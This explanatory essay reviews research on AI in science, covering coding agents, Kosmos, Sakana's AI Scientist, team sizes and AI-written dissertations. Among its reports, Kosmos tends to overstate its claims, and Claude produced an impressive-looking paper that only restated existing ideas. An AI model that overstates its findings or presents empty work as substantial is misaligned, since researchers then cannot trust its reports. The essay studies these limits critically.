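Hiring and promotion committees count papers because counting is quick. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) argues that publication counts, grants and citations already measured production rather than progress, and that AI speeds up production. Two candidates' counts may now also differ because one of them writes with an LLM. A biologist with nine preprints has 50% more than one with six, which is about the increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found on bioRxiv after researchers adopted LLMs.

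A high publication count is also weaker evidence of care than it used to be. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that authors who cited non-existent papers had published much less than their peers before 2023 but had largely caught up by 2025. A committee that looked only at recent publication counts could hardly have distinguished the two groups.

A committee that uses early citations to judge a paper cannot assume they are independent of how the paper was written. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, examined 144,930 papers from the PLoS and Nature families of journals and found that papers with higher estimated LLM use received more citations in their first year and had somewhat younger teams. The comparison does not show that AI writing caused the extra citations, and the measure of LLM use can count professional editing as AI use.

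Publication counts are still somewhat informative. A candidate with several first-author papers has shown that she can finish projects and answer reviewers, and a long gap is still worth asking about. Counts are probably most reliable where each paper needs months of experiments, as in the liver laboratory, because an LLM cannot write up results that do not exist. They are least reliable for preprints in fields where one person with a computer can produce a paper in a week. Some researchers in mathematics have already proposed changes to hiring.

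Committees learn more when they compare candidates in the same field over the same years, and they learn more from peer-reviewed papers than from preprints. At ICML in 2026, 73.4% of submissions were rejected or withdrawn, so acceptance there is still hard to get, even if reviewers often disagree. The best evidence comes from reading two or three of a candidate's papers and asking her to explain the choices in them, which takes far longer than counting papers.

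## Handing analysis and whole projects to AI agents

Scientists who use a chatbot to write code still have to run it, read the error messages and ask for corrections. A coding agent does all of this itself. More autonomous agents also choose what to analyse and write up the findings, so the scientist only sets the goal and judges the results.

### An agent's work on one dataset

Suppose the student in the liver laboratory has blocked her protein in three dishes of cells, left three others untreated, and measured gene activity in 1,000 cells from each dish. She gives the files to a coding agent and asks which genes' activity changed.

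The agent opens the files, works out what each column contains and drafts a plan. The student should read the plan closely, because it contains most of the scientific choices. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026) notes that a coding agent uses the statistical model the user specifies and guesses if the user specifies none. He finds that it usually guesses correctly.

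Next, the agent writes and runs code to clean the data and compare the two groups. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message, corrects the code and tries again. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* tested six LLMs on 40 statistical tasks. The models succeeded 84% of the time when they only wrote the code, and 97% when they could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop.

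The agent then checks its output (for example, that no cells disappeared during cleaning), draws the figures and writes a summary. But the analysis can be wrong even if the code runs without errors. The agent may compare 3,000 treated cells with 3,000 untreated ones as if each cell were a separate experiment. Cells from one dish share the same conditions, so the student has only six independent samples, and small differences between dishes could make hundreds of genes look significant. She will notice the mistake only if she knows enough statistics to check how the code counted her samples.

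An agent's work is easier to check when the answer is already known. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce the results of 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. The agents largely succeeded, but their performance varied by model and paper. Some failures were due to the agents' own errors, and others to papers that did not fully describe their methods.

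### Coding agents in the social sciences

In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers found that junior researchers used coding agents most. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them regularly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Use also varied by field, from 39% of economists to 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers.

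In the survey, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. That is roughly half a paper more each. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects and applied for more grants, but had not submitted more new papers to journals. Coding agents may be too recent for these projects to have reached a journal, or they may help more with starting a project than with finishing it.

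People who were already productive may also have adopted the agents first. Anthropic is now running a randomised experiment that gives researchers its coding agent, Claude Code, which should provide better evidence of cause and effect. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than most social scientists. Even so, 70% of them were more optimistic about AI helping people write publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole.

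### Kosmos

Kosmos, an agent system sold by Edison Scientific, chooses its own analyses (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad goal, such as explaining why cooling protects a mouse's brain from injury. Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten tasks. Some tasks go to an agent that writes and runs analysis code, and the rest go to an agent that searches and reads papers. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record, called a world model, and uses this record to choose the next tasks. Without such a record, agents tend to lose track of long projects.

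A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average the system executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in that time. The scientist cannot intervene until the run ends. Kosmos then writes three or four reports that link every statement to the code or paper behind it.

The data on cooled mice came from a study that was still unpublished. Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the scientists, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out that the brains were making them from scratch, but the data could not settle this because they recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made.

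In other runs, people did more than set the goal. For a run on solar cells, they wrote instructions warning that Kosmos had earlier miscalculated one measure of performance, and telling it to use the scientists' figures if its own differed. In a run on Alzheimer's disease, the researchers preferred the findings from cycle 8 to those from cycle 35, and wrote new titles and summaries for them before Kosmos produced the final report.

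To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each one without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

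The figure for interpretations works out to 11 correct out of only 19, so the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 77%. Some errors were basic. An expert who rechecked one strong correlation found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Kosmos also tended to overstate its claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. Each discovery it describes contains about 25 claims, so at the average error rate about five would be wrong.

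Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation and cancer by checking whether the genes Kosmos had picked predicted an outcome better than genes chosen at random. One set of five genes did no better, and that hypothesis rested on only four cell lines. A 12-gene score for prostate cancer gave an ambiguous result. CDO1, a gene that Kosmos proposed as a predictor of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation, outperformed 99.6% of random genes, and Nusrat and Nusrat considered that hypothesis well supported.

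That conclusion is probably too generous. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 predicted the response at least as well as CDO1, so a system that searches thousands of genes could easily find one this good by chance. The test also used the same cell lines that Kosmos had used, so CDO1 still needs to be tested on new ones.

### The claim of six months' work

Edison says a single Kosmos run does the equivalent of six months of research. The figure is the average of estimates from seven academic groups that collaborated with the company. After reading a Kosmos report, each group estimated how long its laboratory would have taken to produce similar findings without AI, starting from the day it received the data, and the average was 6.14 months. Several of the academics who evaluated Kosmos's discoveries also co-wrote the paper on Kosmos.

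Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and give two reasons to believe this one. The first is that three of Kosmos's discoveries repeated work that had taken scientists about four months each, although Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that the scientists may have spent only part of those months on it. The second is a calculation that allows 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for each of the 166 data analyses in an average run, and 174 working hours a month:

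(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

But a human expert would not read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so the calculation measures how much work Kosmos did, not how much the findings required. The time scientists spent on the three earlier findings is better evidence, but neither comparison includes the time needed to check Kosmos's reports.

The company's later marketing omits these doubts. Edison Scientific's *Accelerating science at scale* promises six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility". The 79.4% figure is the share of statements experts judged accurate, and Mitchener and colleagues warn that repeated runs may not lead to the same discoveries. Edison Scientific now calls the earlier system "Legacy Kosmos", and the published figures may not apply to its replacement.

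### Sakana's AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, takes a project from idea to finished paper. It works only in machine learning, where a computer can run every experiment. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the four phases of its process.

A person chooses a topic. The system proposes ideas within it, plans how to test each one, and discards any that closely resemble existing papers. It then writes code and runs experiments in stages, taking notes and carrying the best version of the code from each stage into the next. Next, it turns the notes into a paper and searches for references. Finally, an LLM reviews the paper five times and combines the reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

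Lu and colleagues found that this automated reviewer matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another. On papers from 2025, it was right 66% of the time when accepted and rejected papers counted equally, the same as human reviewers. But it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers, which makes it a poor filter for weak papers. Lu and colleagues also relied on its scores to conclude that newer LLMs write better papers.

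In a more convincing test, the team submitted three papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organisers' permission. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions but not which ones. One of the three papers scored high enough to get in, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

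Nobody edited the papers, but the team kept the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Without this filtering, the success rate would probably have been lower than one in three.

### Tests of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one question from each of two unpublished papers about AI and gave it to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the LLM, and a separate budget for experiments. Scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, whereas peer reviewers may spend only a few hours on a paper and may not know its subject well.

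The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents struggled to decide what to do when an idea seemed to fail. Their first hypotheses were similar to the human authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and soon gave them up. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

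Each agent could also ask an AI reviewer to criticise its drafts. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the flaws the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their LLM budget unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw much the same failures. The sample was only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Such biases could have changed a borderline grade, but neither paper was close to acceptance.

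Agents have done better where a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as improving the training of a small language model. But in a test by the research group Epoch AI, which they also cite, leading models had not improved at a complex board game after 30 trials, even though they kept notes on what they had learned.

### From particle physics to ecology

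An agent may be more useful to an established scientist who can tell which of its results are worth pursuing. In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, describes guiding Claude through more than 110 drafts of a physics paper. He estimates that the project took two weeks instead of the usual year. But Claude was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge whether its work was accurate.

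In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he instead let Claude look for problems that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations. To predict the results of particle collisions, physicists have to evaluate difficult integrals called Feynman integrals. Schwartz had already worked on finding exact formulas for them from very precise numerical values. Similar calculations appear in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. *BootLoops* (2026), a paper written with Claude's help, lists companion papers on subjects such as evolutionary trees and air quality.

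Schwartz's training prepared him to judge the mathematics but not to know what ecologists want to learn. A formula for how a forest grows could be exact and still rest on assumptions that no ecologist would accept. Many of Claude's first connections were correct but unremarkable. Schwartz then brought in specialists to steer the work toward questions that mattered in their fields. One of them, the computational biologist Martin Hemberg, co-wrote the companion paper on gene activity.

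Claude therefore made it much easier for Schwartz to enter new fields, but he still needed people who knew them. According to the summary of his account, specialists steered the work, but this is weaker assurance than a check by ecologists outside the project. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published both of his accounts.

### Why checking becomes the scarce work

Agents can produce results much faster than people can check them. A Kosmos run produces 75 to 100 claims in half a day. If an expert needs an hour to check each claim, checking a single run takes about two weeks. A laboratory that started a new run every morning would soon have a large backlog of unverified findings. The expert also has to decide which findings matter, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable way to automate this.

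The work is easier where a computer can do the checking. Software can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, and anyone can run a new algorithm to see whether it is faster. Google Research's *Science One Framework* checks AI-written papers by, among other things, comparing the reported score with the score from an independent rerun, which can catch an invented or exaggerated result. A rerun that used the same code would not catch the mistake with the student's six dishes, because it would give the same wrong answer.

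Using another AI system as the judge is also unreliable. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' test correctly rejected the agents' drafts, but all of them were weak, so it might have rejected good ones too. Sakana's reviewer accepted many papers that the conference had rejected.

Repeating an analysis with another agent is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kosmos's most original finding was that as certain neurons age, they lose proteins that normally keep an "eat me" signal hidden, which may lead the brain's immune cells to destroy the neurons. Mitchener and colleagues had their data-analysis agent test this claim on the same data, and all five attempts supported it. But the attempts could share errors, and the prompt included the expected result. Another group's data on mice provided better support, showing the same pattern, though more weakly.

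Even so, gene activity cannot show that immune cells destroy these neurons. That requires laboratory experiments, which can take months. Directly testing some claims, such as a prediction about a disease that develops over decades, takes far longer. Until a claim is tested, other scientists have to decide how much to trust it, and the quality of an AI-written report is little help.

Partial tests can still rule out some false claims. Nusrat and Nusrat recommend stating each AI claim in a form that could be proved false, then comparing the result with what chance alone would produce. Scientists can also withhold some of their data from the agent and test its findings on them. The student in the liver laboratory has only six dishes and cannot spare any, so she would have to grow more cells and repeat the experiment.

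## Who advances faster, and how research teams change

AI can now do much of the coding, analysis and drafting that earned junior scientists their place on a team. This could speed up their careers or leave fewer of them on each project, but most of the data on careers predates ChatGPT.

### The largest study of AI and careers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to focus on scientists who apply them.

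The researchers trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to look for AI-augmented papers, those whose title or abstract shows that AI methods were part of the research. Using ChatGPT only to polish an abstract does not count. The classifier marked 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand to test it, and it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed papers.

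Scientists with at least one AI-augmented paper published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those with none, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To study careers, Hao and colleagues treated a paper's last author as the project's leader. They classed scientists as junior until their first paper as last author, and as established from then on. They followed 2.28 million scientists who started as juniors.

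| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first leading a project, for those who did | 8.70 years | 7.33 years |
| Chance of ever leading a project | about 40% | 45% |
| Junior scientists per paper | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Established scientists per paper | 4.01 | 3.58 |

The figures on career advancement compare people who have published at least one AI-augmented paper with people who never have. The team figures compare AI-augmented papers with other papers, so they do not show that teams shrank over time. Teams in general grew over the period.

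### How the 1.37 years is calculated

The gap of 1.37 years comes from a survival model, a standard way to describe how long people stay in one state before they leave it:

S ≈ e^(−λt)

Here S is the share of future leaders who have not yet led a project t years after their first paper, and λ is the rate at which they become leaders. Hao and colleagues estimated λ as 0.130 for scientists who did not use AI and 0.158 for those who did. After five years:

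e^(−0.130 × 5) ≈ 0.52

e^(−0.158 × 5) ≈ 0.45

So 52% of the first group were still junior, compared with 45% of the AI users. The model assumes that the rate never changes, in which case the average wait is 1 ÷ λ, or about 7.7 and 6.3 years. The published figures are a year longer because the researchers averaged only waits of more than one year. With a constant rate, someone who is still junior after the first year can expect to wait another 1 ÷ λ years from then:

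1 ÷ 0.130 + 1 ≈ 8.7 years

1 ÷ 0.158 + 1 ≈ 7.3 years

A constant rate is unrealistic for any one person, since few students lead a project in the second year of a PhD, but the curves fit the data closely.

### Why AI may not explain the gap

Anyone with at least one AI-augmented paper counts as an AI user. People who write more papers have more chances to be counted, as in the study of preprint authors by Kusumegi and colleagues, so the AI group would be more productive even if AI helped no one. The AI paper may also have come after the scientist first led a project, in which case it cannot have helped her become a project leader.

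Hao and colleagues addressed selection effects by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar. AI users still published more and received more citations. The researchers take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. The comparison covers output, not promotion, and it may miss differences between laboratories. Of two students with equal records at 26, one may work in a laboratory with a large dataset, a computing budget and a well-known head, while the other does not.

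The way scientists were selected for the career analysis would also, by itself, make AI users' average wait to lead a project shorter. The researchers excluded everyone who published after 2022, to be sure how each career turned out. Someone who started in 2012 could therefore be included only if she had stopped publishing within about ten years, so she could not have waited longer than that to lead a project, while someone who started in 1985 could have waited 30 years. AI users are concentrated in the later years because the share of scientists using AI grew more than a hundredfold from 1980 to 2025. The description of the model mentions no adjustment for starting year.

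The evidence that AI users are more likely to become established at all is statistically weak. In four of the six fields, the difference reached only P < 0.2, so chance would produce a gap this large up to one time in five if AI made no difference. Researchers usually require one in twenty. In the other two fields, the difference did not reach even P < 0.2.

These careers are also weak evidence about the effects of ChatGPT, which appeared only a month before the cut-off. Across the whole set of papers, the most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few. Convolutional neural networks, used mainly on images, were also common. Learning to use these methods well takes months and some knowledge of statistics. A student who could use them in 2010 had a skill that her department probably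 lacked, and she may have advanced faster for that reason. That reason doesn't apply to a student who uses an LLM in 2026, because nearly everyone else has one too.

Expertise still seems to matter for citations. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) reports that established scientists gain more from citing any AI research, while junior scientists gain more from citing it heavily. This may be because junior scientists have to become known for AI work, while established ones can add a little AI to the reputation they already have.

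### Better odds for fewer people

If AI projects have room for fewer junior scientists, they may produce fewer project leaders even though each junior has a better chance of becoming one. Suppose there are 100 projects without AI and 100 with it, and that each place on a paper is held by a different person. The projects without AI have 289 juniors, of whom 40%, or roughly 115, go on to lead a project. The projects with AI have 199 juniors, of whom 45%, or about 90, become leaders.

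The total number of junior places need not fall if AI also leads to more projects. Keeping it the same would take about 45% more projects. AI users publish more papers than other scientists by a much wider margin than that, but for the reasons above it is unclear how much of the difference is due to AI.

Some of the pattern may come from the definitions. A scientist counts as established after being last author once. AI-augmented papers average 5.57 authors, compared with 6.90 for other papers, so each author is more likely to be last. When people lead a project sooner, they also leave the junior group sooner, which lowers the number of juniors per paper even if no one loses a place on a team.

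The type of project probably matters more. If the liver laboratory trained a neural network to recognise scarring in existing scans, nobody would need to grow cells, and the paper would need fewer students than one based on experiments. The same laboratory could run both kinds of project without dismissing anyone. The lower number of juniors shows that AI-augmented projects use less junior labour. The total number of junior positions would fall only if these projects replaced the others.

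### Teams since ChatGPT

Studies of papers written with LLMs also find smaller teams, but the difference is much smaller than the gap of 1.33 authors that Hao and colleagues found. They compared projects that used AI as a research method with all other projects, whereas using an LLM to write up an experiment does not change how many people it took to run. Zhang and colleagues compared papers with strong signs of AI writing with papers that lacked them, matched by journal, discipline and the authors' earlier records. In the PLoS journals, papers with these signs averaged 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for the others. In the Nature journals, the gap was about the same size but could have been due to chance.

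The two studies measure seniority differently, so their results can both be true even though they seem to disagree. Hao and colleagues found fewer juniors, meaning people who have never led a project, on AI papers. Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written papers had authors with shorter careers, by about 0.6 years on average in both families of journals. A team can have fewer juniors and still have a shorter average career if its leaders are earlier in their careers. In the Nature journals, the AI-written papers had fewer authors with careers of 30 years or more, while the share of beginners hardly differed.

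Younger teams may also be more willing to use LLMs. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* found the fastest growth among the scientists who would make a team look young, so the age gap probably reflects differences in who uses LLMs more than any effect of LLMs on teams.

Language explains part of the change in team size. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found that in *PLoS ONE*, a large general science journal, teams whose first author was not a native English speaker shrank from an average of 6.54 authors in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025. Teams whose first author was a native speaker averaged 6.61 in both years. Teams with non-native first authors also worked less with native speakers, so an LLM may have replaced a colleague who used to correct the English. That colleague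 may have been an established scientist abroad rather than a student.

### More scientists publish alone

The share of papers with a single author fell for decades as research became more specialised. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) reports that on the preprint server arXiv it fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 11.2% in 2025 and 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the share rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject areas, so the growth of one field does not explain it. Single-authored papers rarely gain authors later, and 99.88% of those that had one author in April 2022 still had one four years later.

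The increase in single-author papers is largest in fields where one person can finish a project at a desk. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted arXiv papers outside computer science. The number of single-author papers rose by about 70% in a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. In quantitative biology, it rose by 44% while the number of papers by teams fell by 9%. In experimental particle physics, where large collaborations share the detectors, the single-author share did not rise.

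Researchers disagree about when the change began. Contaldi places it in the last months of 2025, when AI companies released models that could work for long periods on their own. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, puts it three years earlier, at the release of ChatGPT. He used OpenAlex, a database that covers far more fields and journals than arXiv, and found that the trend in single authorship turned upward in 23 of 26 fields.

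Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a turn. Matsui measured the change in slope, so he counted even a slowing decline as a turn. The single-author share was rising after 2022 in only 11 of the 26 fields. He also chose the date in advance, while Contaldi searched for the date that best fitted the data. When Alsudais repeated his own count with journal articles in OpenAlex, the share was still falling in 2024 and rose in 2025. The steep rise since late 2025 is therefore more certain than a turning point in 2022.

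None of these studies shows that AI caused the rise, but Matsui offers some evidence that it did. Scientists who had always published with others began to publish alone. They stayed about as close to their earlier subjects as scientists who kept publishing in teams, but their papers covered a 23% narrower range of content. Single-author papers also shifted towards computational work. One would expect these changes if scientists were using LLMs to do alone part of what they used to do with colleagues. The three studies were themselves produced in roughly this way, each by a single author who used AI models to help with the code and the text.

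The effect on junior scientists depends on who is publishing alone. Students may have gained independence because they no longer need senior co-authors, or professors may no longer need students, which leaves fewer junior places. Contaldi could not distinguish these cases because arXiv does not record career stage. Matsui found the change among both newcomers and long-established authors, and perhaps slightly more among the most senior.

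The trend will also complicate later studies of careers. The only author of a paper is also its last author, so under Hao and colleagues' definition, a student who publishes alone immediately counts as an established scientist, even without a grant, a laboratory or a team to lead.

### Who does what on a team

Many journals now ask authors to state their contributions using CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as conceptualisation, software and supervision. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, examined these statements in 137,120 multi-author papers. The share of papers listing software work rose from 40.6% in 2020–2022 to 43.4% in 2023–2025, and the share listing validation (checking results) rose from 54.1% to 55.2%. Papers with stronger signs of AI writing were more likely to list both.

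Conceptualisation, supervision, project administration and winning funds were all listed slightly less often in contribution statements. This does not show that scientists think or manage less, because changes of a percentage point or two may reflect how carefully people fill in the statements. Every paper starts from somebody's idea, for example, so a statement that lists nobody under conceptualisation is incomplete.

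The way authors share roles has changed more clearly. The average author had 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025, mainly because co-authors listed fewer of the same roles. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, found the same in about 117,000 *PLoS ONE* papers. Fewer people took part in each task than earlier trends would predict, especially in developing the idea, carrying out the research and writing.

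These results are compatible with the rise in software work, because more papers can involve code while fewer people on each paper write it. Zheng and colleagues counted the papers on which anyone wrote software, whereas Bianchini and Coroama counted how many people shared each task. But Bianchini and Coroama's study adds less confirmation than its size suggests, because 94% of the papers in Zheng and colleagues' study also came from PLoS journals, so the two samples overlap heavily.

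Bianchini and Coroama also compared new teams, whose members had never worked together, with old teams, whose members all had, and found that the changes were concentrated in the new teams. This is some evidence that the work itself changed, because old and new teams should have changed alike if scientists had only filled in their contribution statements differently. Old teams have settled habits, and their heads may be reluctant to take a task from someone who has always done it. However, the statements cannot show what AI did. For example, if a postdoc has Claude write all the code, the journal lists the postdoc under software.

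### What established scientists delegate, check and keep

AI lets some established scientists return to analysis they had left to junior colleagues. Alyssa Goodman, an astronomer at the Harvard & Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that her group had struggled for years to separate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in the data. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes, and the group now plans several papers on the result.

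Contaldi also used his study of arXiv as an experiment in delegating research to an AI agent. He gave the agent the questions, and it retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft. He intervened about 60 times and reviewed the analysis. The complete draft took 3.75 hours, and he estimates that the same work would have taken him at least a week without the agent. A supervisor might once have given a project of that size, with public data and a clear question, to a new student.

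Sokol reports that astrophysicists also use agents to search the literature, write proposals for telescope time and make a first pass through other scientists' proposals. That last use could harm applicants, who may never know that an agent misread their proposal, whereas a professor who lets an agent write bad code will probably find out.

Established scientists can delegate to AI more safely because they can recognise wrong answers. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group at the same centre, asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole under an alternative theory of gravity. Claude reported an interesting result and produced an impressive-looking paper. Garraffo, who had worked on such theories early in her career, saw that the paper only restated existing ideas in a complicated way. Someone new to the subject could easily have believed it.

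Bianchini and Coroama build on the work of economists who describe two ways in which AI can change who does a task. It can open the task to more people, as when a social scientist with little training in statistics becomes able to analyse data. It can also restrict the task to experts, because only they can tell which of the AI's answers are right. Garraffo's problem and the physics paper that Schwartz produced with Claude are both examples of the second. In such work AI makes experience more valuable, and an experienced researcher may no longer need an assistant.

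Checking takes time as well as knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI shifts work between tasks and adds verification, without reducing the total amount of work. Contaldi's afternoon is a counterexample if his estimate is right, but he was checking a single analysis that he had designed himself. The head of a large laboratory may have to check the work of six people and their agents, done with methods she has never used.

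Established scientists seem most inclined to keep the choice of question for themselves. Bao and colleagues found that senior scientists in every field were reluctant to pursue an AI's hypotheses, most of all in the social sciences. Established scientists also use their freedom to choose. Zheng and colleagues found that scientists with long careers changed direction more after 2022, while those with short careers hardly did. A year on an unfamiliar subject that leads nowhere is usually too great a risk for a postdoc with two years left on a contract, but not for a tenured professor.

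AI's effect on supervision is less clear. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, Garraffo's deputy, uses Claude to write code and to build a model for solar physics. He told Sokol that he could turn many of the things he discusses with students into prompts and get results much faster, but that he hadn't wanted to say so in front of them. He is not sure he wants to work that way, because he sees science as something people do together, but he feels pressure to be more productive.

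These accounts come from physicists and astronomers, who work largely with mathematics and data. The head of the liver laboratory has less choice, because even if an agent took over the analysis and much of the first draft, she would still need someone to grow the cells. In most laboratories, that person is a student or a postdoc.

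## Learning to do research and finding a first job

Students learn to be scientists by doing the work that keeps a laboratory running, such as growing cells, cleaning data and drafting papers. AI can now do much of the computer work. A laboratory may therefore get the same results while its students learn less, and it may need fewer beginners.

### How routine work teaches judgement

Suppose the student in the liver laboratory analyses her six dishes without an agent and mistakenly counts each cell as a separate sample. Her supervisor asks how many dishes she grew, and when she corrects the analysis, most of the genes she had found are no longer significant. She has lost a week, but she will probably ask the same question about every later dataset. An agent that did the analysis correctly would have saved her the week, but she would not have learned to ask the question. If the agent had made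 the mistake, she might never have noticed it.

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, describes research tasks as both producing results and teaching researchers to weigh evidence and make decisions independently. Writing is one of these tasks. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) argue in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* that scientists often discover a failure of logic or method only when they have to state an idea precisely. A student who leaves the writing to an LLM may miss such a failure.

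She may also be unable to check what AI produces. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives the example of difference-in-differences, a common social science method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. A student who has worked through a difficult case by hand can see when AI-written code tests that assumption wrongly, but one who has learned only which command to run cannot.

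Today's established scientists learned their field before LLMs existed, which is how Garraffo could recognize the flaws in Claude's paper on black holes. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns that scientists without this grounding could use scientific tools but not question them, and would have to rely on AI to review papers too. An article from Boston University says that a handful of companies could raise the price of AI tools or withdraw them.

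This argument assumes that people have to do a task themselves before they can check it. Some evidence from other professions supports this assumption. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes how automation in aircraft left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which they need most when the automation fails. In medicine, experienced doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. But that study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain the drop. A randomised trial had also found that this type of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it.

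### Earlier tools also removed routine work

Scientists once did long calculations by hand, and few people think statistical software made them worse at research. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies, taken together, points against a general loss of skill. A student who spends less time on file formats and commas may spend more time designing experiments.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* questions the comparison with calculators. A calculator carries out a narrow procedure, and the user still has to understand the problem well enough to know what to calculate. An LLM can also decide what to calculate. This objection is convincing when an agent chooses the statistical model, but much less so when it reformats a table.

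AI can also teach students. A supervisor may have an hour a week for each student, while an LLM can explain an error message at any hour, as often as the student asks. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 students, 79 of whom had used AI for their theses. Of those users, 73% consulted it when they were stuck, 61% used it for data analysis, and only 34% described it as a tool that wrote for them. A survey cannot show whether getting help when stuck gives a student the hint she needs or spares her the thinking that would have taught her most.

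### AI writing in American dissertations

Gross and colleagues collected the records of about 226,000 people who earned PhDs in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. The set is nearly complete for the sciences and covers about 85% of engineers. They ran every dissertation abstract through Pangram, a detector of AI writing, then used a random sample of full dissertations to confirm that AI writing in the abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest. They found no AI writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026.

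Pangram detected AI writing in 1.7% of abstracts in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025, according to *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李惠钰, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s report on the study. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. AI writing was also more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and at lower-ranked programmes. It is rarer in philosophy; *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the same researchers found it in 1.3% of philosophy dissertations in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% of those they had analysed so far for 2026.

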